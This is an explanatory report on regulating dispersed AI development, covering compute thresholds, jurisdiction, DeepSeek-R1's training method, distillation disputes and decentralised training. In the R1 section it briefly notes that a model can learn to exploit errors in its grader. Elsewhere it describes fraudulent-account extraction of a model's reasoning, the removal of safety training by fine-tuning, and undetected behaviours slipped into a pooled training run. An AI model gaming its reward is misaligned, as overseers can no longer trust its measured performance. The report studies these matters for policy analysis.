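# Governing AI Development Spread Across Thousands of Developers Worldwide

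## Who can build capable AI, and where a regulator's power stops

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Researchers publish many of the methods for training models, cloud companies rent out the computers, and some developers post weights for anyone to download. People in many countries can therefore build or adapt an AI system without asking any government's permission.

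Governments have started to regulate these developers. The European Union has its AI Act, California has a statute on the most advanced models, and the United States restricts exports of chips used to train AI. Each measure affects only some developers, and no public authority supervises them all. How much that matters depends on who the developers are, what resources they need, and which governments can control those resources.

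### What a developer needs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people have to combine: data, algorithms and compute (computing power). Data, algorithms and trained models are hard for a government to withhold because they are easy to copy, and the owner keeps the original. Chips are easier to control. A large training run needs thousands of them in one place, drawing a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, inspectors can measure what they do, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making them. Price also keeps people out. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

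The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training program works out the correction. By this formula, training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, takes far less compute. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion new tokens takes about 1/15,600 of the original compute.

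### The companies at the frontier, and everyone else

Few organisations train frontier models, the ones at or near the highest capability of their time. Epoch AI searched company releases, leaderboards and popular downloads and found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its list runs to mid-2025. Twelve developers made these models. By developer's home country, 26 are American, four Chinese, two French (both from Mistral) and one Saudi (from the oil company Aramco). The count is uncertain because many companies no longer disclose training compute. Epoch AI often inferred it from test scores, a method that misses by a factor of 2.2 on average, and could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold. The total has surely grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models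 above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the earlier threshold, by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80.

Developers who fine-tune existing models are far more numerous. They start from an open-weight model, whose weights the original developer has published and cannot recall. Hugging Face, the largest public host for such files, had more than two million models by late 2025. That number overstates how many developers there are, since many entries are conversions, compressed copies or successive versions of the same base model, but even allowing generously for this, there are still thousands. Many are ordinary businesses. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said many EU companies modify existing models and do not develop their own.

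University groups and small companies also build specialised models from scratch, for tasks such as protein design or speech transcription. No list like the frontier one covers them. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half were prominent enough for its database of notable models. Records quickly become sparse below that level. Epoch's search for models above 10^25 FLOP found none in biology, a field where even a small model might do serious harm.

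### Where the chips are

In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share includes chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records, which are unusually informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same article reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China holds about 18% of the chips by number. China's share of compute is lower than its share of chips because Chinese buyers rely more on less powerful chips.

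Smuggling makes all of this less certain. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the combined capacity of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They usually rent them from another company, which a regulator may have power over even when it has none over the developer.

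### Making a rule and making it stick

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, a state's authority to make a rule that covers someone, from jurisdiction to enforce, its authority to compel that person to obey by seizing goods, searching premises or making an arrest. A state can make rules that cover people abroad, but it ordinarily cannot enforce them in another state's territory without that state's consent, a principle that the Permanent Court of International Justice set down in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

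A state usually claims authority to regulate on one of three grounds. Territory covers what happens inside its borders. Nationality covers its citizens and companies wherever they operate. Effects, the most contested ground, covers conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. American courts developed it largely in antitrust cases.

Territory and company nationality can give a government quite different leverage over the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record where each country has a position. Switzerland has nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activity is enough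 on its own to establish government control.

The EU reaches further than either. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has to comply wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers give the Commission leverage over a company with European customers, but much less over a team that sells nothing in Europe and keeps no money there.

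A team in country A might rent chips in country B, train a model with a method that researchers published in country C, and post the weights on a host in country D.

| State | What it could order | Whom it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| A, home of the team | Register the project, test the model, stop training, keep the weights private | The team, by fines, searches or arrest |
| B, location of the chips | Check customers' identities, report large training runs, cut off a customer | The operator of the data centre |
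| C, source of the method | Limits on what its own researchers publish in future | Those researchers, and nobody on the team |
| D, location of the host | Take the weights down or restrict downloads | The host, but not the people abroad who already have the file |

A has by far the strongest position, provided it knows about the project. B can intervene while the run is under way, but afterwards it can only use the operator's records. If the operator's parent company is in another state, that state also has a claim based on nationality, and the country that supplied the chips may have attached export conditions to them. C is close to powerless because the method is already published. D can remove one copy, but if a stranger has uploaded the file to a host elsewhere, D has to ask another government for help.

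The state where the harm occurs may be none of the four. It can make the team's conduct a crime under its own law because the conduct caused harm there. To punish anyone, it needs A to extradite or prosecute them, or a team member to enter its territory. In the meantime, it can order its own internet providers and app stores to block the model.

Each state has the most power over a small project before publication, which is also when outsiders have the least reason to notice it. A team that rented 64 H100s for a month and kept them about 40% busy would use less than 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every current compute threshold.

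### What brings a developer under an AI law

Most laws aimed at frontier AI decide whom they cover with a training compute threshold, an amount of compute above which duties begin. The EU has two. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a first indication that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate language, images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and its provider has to notify the Commission and take steps on safety and security, even if the weights are open. The Commission can also designate a model below this second threshold as carrying systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the makers of such models as "a handful of companies".

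California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for reporting duties until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

Compute thresholds miss nearly all fine-tuners. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or more than five trillion tokens of extra training. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold. The Commission left this gap deliberately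 because it did not want to impose a frontier company's paperwork on small businesses. But a cheap fine-tune can also remove a model's safety training, and the one-third rule does not distinguish this from training the model on a company's product catalogue.

Regulation can also miss teams that build specialised models. A model for a narrow task such as transcription is not general-purpose even above 10^23 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Sastry and colleagues favour using compute to govern AI, but they list narrow models with dangerous abilities and small compute budgets among the limits of this approach.

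The threshold is imprecise even at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding by working through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what a regulator should count when a run crashes and restarts from a saved point, or when a company uses one model to generate training data for another. Different states could answer differently, and developers would have a reason to pick the answer that keeps them under the threshold.

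Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their rules would apply above a certain level of a measure such as total annual spending on AI research or on compute, which in the United States would cover the five to ten firms they consider to be at the frontier. Such a law could also cover practices that aren't tied to a particular model, such as how a firm protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. California's SB 53 goes partway by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A size test deliberately excludes almost every fine-tuner and specialised team. It can also exclude a frontier developer that is new or spends little, which is harder to defend.

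The remaining option is to regulate uses of AI such as hiring, lending and medical decisions. These rules can reach all three groups, whatever their budgets, but only once they put a system to a regulated use. A fine-tuner who only publishes weights has not used the model on anyone, and the AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which covers much academic work. A frontier company can likewise train a dangerous model and keep it in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that dangerous properties, if they arise at all, will probably arise during training, before there is any use to regulate.

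### How dispersed is AI development?

Some researchers think that rules built around large computers will not work for much longer. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation*, expects smaller, decentralised, open models that are easier to augment and easier to train undetected. Caputo argued in January 2025 that if companies could no longer gain much from pretraining, the initial and most compute-intensive stage, and found improvements elsewhere, many more of them would be able to build frontier models. This would be a problem for regulators, who have implicitly relied on knowing all the companies that matter.

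Frontier training has not dispersed in that way so far, so those who stress concentration have the stronger argument about the frontier. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's notable models up to August 2026 shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Demand for chips has not weakened either. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity doubles every nine months.

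They have a weaker case on everything below it, because even a small share of the world's AI chips is a large number. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 giant data centres, finished or under construction, were equal to about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million H100 equivalents. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, less than one ten-thousandth of that total. A country with 1% of the total could host more than a hundred such runs at once. The open-weight models that everyone else adapts also keep improving, some months behind the closed ones.

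Almost every developer, however dispersed the field, lives under a government that can make and enforce rules. Where governments fail to control developers, it is mostly because they lack knowledge or motive. A government may not know that a team exists. If it does know, it may decide to do nothing, because the harm may fall abroad while the jobs and prestige stay at home. A few strict states can still accomplish a good deal by regulating chips, since a chip is in one place at a time. Weights can be copied, so one permissive state may be enough to supply everyone else.

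## DeepSeek-R1: what happens when a training method is published

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a larger model than o1-mini that also reasons at length. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, and researchers elsewhere tried to work it out. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model with similar scores. DeepSeek posted the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, and described the training method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but did not release the training data. After that, any team with a suitable base model and some chips could try the method.

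### How the method works

DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had already trained to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem whose solution is known. DeepSeek used 16 per problem.
2. A simple program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Answers also earn a reward for following the required format.
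3. The training program works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average. This is the answer's advantage: (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Leaving format aside, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that are hard for the model but that it can sometimes solve.

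DeepSeek researchers had already published this technique, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in 2024. An older, widely used method needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's technique compares the answers with each other instead, which saves memory and computing time. DeepSeek also capped how much one update could change the model and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

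DeepSeek first applied the method to V3 without showing it any worked solutions. This version, called R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work, but the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek added some readable examples, fine-tuned on about 800,000 more, and ran further reinforcement learning.

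The method works best where a program can check the answer. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade answers, because the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in the grading. When DeepSeek used a neural network to score helpfulness, the scores went up while performance on programming problems went down. This affects which capabilities spread, because a computer can quickly test whether a software attack works, while testing a new pathogen takes a laboratory.

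### What the reported costs leave out

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.576 million. A later revision of the R1 paper put the reasoning stage at 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 512 chips running for twelve days, or $294,000 at the same rate.

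These figures cover only the work that went directly into the finished models. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figure excludes the cost of V3 and of preliminary experiments on a smaller model. Neither includes salaries. Both figures also assume the developer rents its chips, whereas buying the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3 would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

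Trial runs add to the cost of developing a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model with 32 billion weights, estimates a cost of $2.75 million at the same $2 an hour, but this largely assumes the developers already know their best recipe. In one stage of fine-tuning, they ran four versions side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to choose a single setting.

DeepSeek's figure for V3 is plausible for a single training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict the chip-hours from the model's size and data, and arrived at 2.5 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3, to train Llama 3.1, which was no better.

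Compute matters more than price under the law. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of California's. The reasoning stage added about 5% to the chip-hours. An outsider who downloaded V3 and repeated that stage would have stayed far below the European Commission's one-third mark for modified models.

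### Cheap reproductions

Within days, Pan, Zhang and colleagues released *TinyZero* (2025), a small reproduction of R1-Zero. They took a model with three billion weights from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Their published script uses two chips. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, and the reproduction cost about $30, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale, but Pan and colleagues tested it on one game and did not reproduce R1's general ability in mathematics and programming.

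In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no reinforcement learning. They collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each, and kept 1,000 examples. To choose them, they dropped questions that smaller models could answer, favoured long chains of reasoning and spread the selection over 50 subject areas. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. Generating the data and running the many comparison experiments cost extra.

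The fine-tuned model solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems (57%), against eight (27%) for the Qwen model it started from. Part of the gain came from software that the researchers ran during use. It added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, and the model often went on to find its mistake. R1 still scored much higher, at 79.8%, as did another Qwen model, the same size as the researchers' model, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, at 72.6%.

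Muennighoff and colleagues graded the 1,000 example answers and found only 53.6% correct. The examples still helped, which suggests that they mostly taught the model how to lay out and check its reasoning, using knowledge it already had. DeepSeek also concluded that base models already contain much of the potential for complex reasoning. Both reproductions were so cheap because they drew on this potential in base models that Alibaba had already paid to train and given away. Many people can afford a $30 experiment, but they depend on the far fewer companies that publish good base models.

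### From R1 to the open models of 2026

R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. It scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that businesses pay closed models to do. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, about twice the volume that OpenAI's interface for developers had handled in late March.

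Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks. In each era after the first, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. Three eras give only two comparisons, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The underlying pattern is more convincing, with a leading company pulling ahead by finding something new and others working out what it did and catching up, until the next advance reopens the gap.

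### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on R1's outputs, and R1's licence lets anyone else do the same. The dispute is over developers who breach a competitor's terms of service by distilling its model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the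 reasoning behind a finished answer, producing the kind of training material used for s1. Others had Claude grade answers so that its scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also argues that these developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. That claim is harder to establish, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained, since a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to change a Qwen model considerably. Developers can also pick up a competitor's outputs unintentionally. DeepSeek says V3's training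 data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models because they were already on the web, and that it did not add any deliberately.

Several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusations, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. By mid-October, the United States had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

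The companies have done more. Anthropic built software to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened its identity checks and shared what it found with other companies. Zhou reports that in October it also restricted users' ability to edit the record of a conversation, which had been a way to extract Claude's reasoning. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't stop it entirely, because a company that sells answers to the public has to let customers see them.

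Access appears to have become harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in November that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new US rules on overseas data centres, were delaying releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Because the two restrictions arrived together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The restrictions also affect each other, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls by giving developers another way to gain capability.

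### How fast methods improve

R1 is an example of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of how fast that compute falls vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

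If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about two years. If they improve sixtyfold a year, that drop will take less than seven months. A fixed compute threshold would soon miss models that regulators meant it to cover. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, concludes that they would have to keep lowering the threshold, monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and probably restrict some research.

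Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers can measure how much less compute a given capability needs, or how much more capability a given amount of compute provides. "Capability" can mean predicting text or passing a test. Comparisons over short periods are especially unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation could turn a fivefold saving in one month into an annual improvement of about 244 million times (5^12).

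Distillation also distorts estimates of training efficiency. The s1 model learned from reasoning generated by Gemini, whose training someone else had paid for. Its gain in efficiency looks remarkable when we leave out Gemini's training and count only the compute used to train the Qwen model and fine-tune it for 26 minutes.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the size of many efficiency gains depends on how much compute a developer uses. An earlier study had found that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.83 a year. But compute budgets for notable models have been growing about fourfold a year, so much of what looks like steady progress in methods may come from running them at a larger scale. If so, a published method may be worth much less to a small team than to a large company.

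### Who gains from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of training becoming cheaper through better chips or algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits rich developers too.

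Suppose a capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. Once methods and chips together are ten times as efficient, a company with $10 million can train a similar model, but the leader can spend $100 million on one that would previously have cost $1 billion.

A dangerous capability will usually appear first at a few large companies and spread later. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to focus first on the largest developers and to prepare defences before the capability spreads. They make an exception for small specialised models, and note that in some fields attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model offers little protection. The largest developers' lead can also shrink where extra performance stops being useful. If a somewhat weaker model is already good enough to do serious harm, having a better one does little to reduce the danger.

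In their basic model, everyone gets the improvements at the same time. But by 2023 the leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods, so they kept the gains to themselves. DeepSeek partly reversed this for reasoning models by publishing how it trained R1. OpenAI and Google could read the R1 paper too, though, and they had more chips to use in applying its methods.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the leaders' advantage to shrink anyway, because each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms. Performance is measured by loss, a model's average error when it predicts text, which falls as training compute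 C grows:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

On these assumptions, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending about $340 million, and to 0.01 after twenty.

The last term of the formula is a floor of 1.7 on loss, which no amount of compute can get below. Both developers are approaching the same floor, so the gap in loss between them has to close eventually. But Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a small gap in loss means a small gap in what the models can do. Very few of the tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so a model that cannot add may have only a slightly higher loss than one that can. A slight advantage may also decide the outcome of a contest, such as one between a hacker and a defender. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, the method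 behind R1, which does not train a model to imitate a fixed body of text.

Their data are mixed. Models that are cheap to run have come much closer to the best ones. But with model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models looks constant or even growing, though they call this evidence inconclusive.

The case for convergence is therefore much stronger for people who use models than for people who train them. Someone with little money can now run a model that is not far behind the frontier, because a well-funded developer trained it and published the weights. Nobody has shown that training a model from scratch for $1,000 comes close. Moonshot expects that losing chips would double the time between its releases, which also suggests that compute still matters a good deal.

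### Why governments rarely stop publication

US export rules could not have prevented the R1 paper's publication, because a Chinese company was publishing its own work. They would not have stopped an American company from publishing such a paper either. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial technology, exempt published unclassified technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as a paper on a public website. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

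The Commerce Department can narrow the exemption, and has done so for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. A broad restriction on AI papers would be harder to defend in court because of a 1990s dispute over encryption.

At the time, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The government controlled exports of encryption code on disk but not on paper, so people abroad could buy the book and scan it.

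Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program along with a paper about it. The State Department said this required a licence, and Bernstein sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before there was a new decision. That same year, another appeals court found in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The cases provide some precedent, but it is weaker than its reputation, and neither case dealt with anything like model weights.

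The comparison with encryption fits the R1 paper better than the R1 weights. The paper consists of explanations and equations written for other researchers, which is close to the kind of speech that courts protect most strongly. The weights are a file of 671 billion numbers. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read weights that way, and a court might regard them as closer to a machine than to a text.

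The PGP encryption software was complete when its author published it, so anyone with an ordinary computer could use it at full strength. R1's training method, however, needs a strong base model and hundreds of chips to produce results comparable to R1's, so a government that cannot suppress the paper may still be able to control the hardware. Hardware controls do not help once someone has published the trained weights, which need far less hardware to run.

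The harms differ too. Strong encryption made surveillance harder, but it also protected banks, businesses and citizens, and outside experts made it safer by studying the published code. Publishing AI methods has similar benefits for research and competition. But if a method made it much easier to build a weapon, the government would have a stronger argument for restricting it than it had against Zimmermann or Bernstein. It would still have to show that the restriction was narrow and likely to work, and showing that it would work is difficult once copies are abroad.

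In the 1990s, American software companies wanted to sell encryption overseas and lobbied against export controls. Today the leading American AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and they do so without a government order. DeepSeek had different interests and was subject to a different government. Italy's data protection authority took action against its chatbot within days of R1's release, but the paper and the weights stayed online.

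## Covenant-72B: a model trained by strangers over the internet

Publishing R1's method did not give anyone the chips to train a base model, but people who each control some chips can pool them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind up to March 2026, which produced a language model with 72.7 billion weights. At least 70 participants contributed computing power over the internet, without needing approval from Covenant AI, the start-up that organised the run.

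### Training with little communication

In ordinary training, many chips work on different pieces of text at once and then combine their corrections to the weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips do this several times a second, which is why developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by the same procedure over typical home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

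Low-communication training makes the exchanges rare and small. Google DeepMind researchers introduced a widely used version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Covenant AI used a descendant of it:

1. All participants start with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for 30 steps.
3. Each works out how far its weights have moved and uploads a compressed record of the change.
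4. Everyone downloads the changes, averages them and applies the average to the starting copy, so that all the copies match again.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50, and three participants move it to 0.56, 0.53 and 0.50. The average change is +0.03, so all three begin the next round at 0.53.

A list of changes to 72.7 billion weights takes up about 290 gigabytes at full precision. Covenant AI's software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096, kept only the 64 largest changes in each block and stored those at very low precision. This cut the upload to about 2 gigabytes. Each participant also kept a record of what it had left out and carried most of it into the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually uploaded. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were training almost 95% of the time.

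The copies drift apart while they train alone, so their average is somewhat worse than a model whose chips stay in constant contact. The gap grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight worsens the model as much as cutting the training compute by a third. A rough extrapolation suggests 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

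### Who took part, and how the run checked their work

Each participant needed at least eight B200s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced after the H100, so the strangers who took part were not hobbyists. The software accepted updates from up to 20 participants per round and from 16.9 on average, so at least 135 chips were contributing on average. The 6,190 rounds add up to about three months of running time.

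Participants were paid through Bittensor, a network that rewards work on AI tasks with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Bittensor records accounts and payments on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. Because anyone could join and earn money, Covenant AI needed a way to detect participants who did poor work or none. Each round, its scoring program, Gauntlet, applied a small sample of the updates to the model and measured how much each one reduced the model's error on a little text. Gauntlet combined these results into a running ranking. It also ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model still matched the shared one.

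Gauntlet also checked for copying. It assigned each participant particular data, and an honest update should improve the model more on that data than on other text. If an update improved the model more on random text, the participant got a negative score. Finally, the software rescaled unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and Gauntlet left out roughly seven of them. Some were left out despite doing nothing wrong, because Covenant AI kept more participants active than it needed so that it could replace any who dropped out. The checks seem to have worked well enough to produce a good model. However, lower error on web text is better evidence that a participant did the work than that nobody slipped an unwanted behaviour into the model.

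### How good the model is

The training data came to about 1.1 trillion tokens. Nearly all of it was web text, followed by 14 billion tokens of a more carefully chosen mixture with instructions, code and mathematics. The usual formula gives the compute:

6 × 72.7 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a seventh of the compute for DeepSeek-V3, a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a two-hundredth of California's 10^26.

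Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained with pooled computing power, and with two conventionally trained models, Meta's Llama 2 and LLM360's K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

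| Model | Weights | Where it was trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| K2 | 65 billion | Data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

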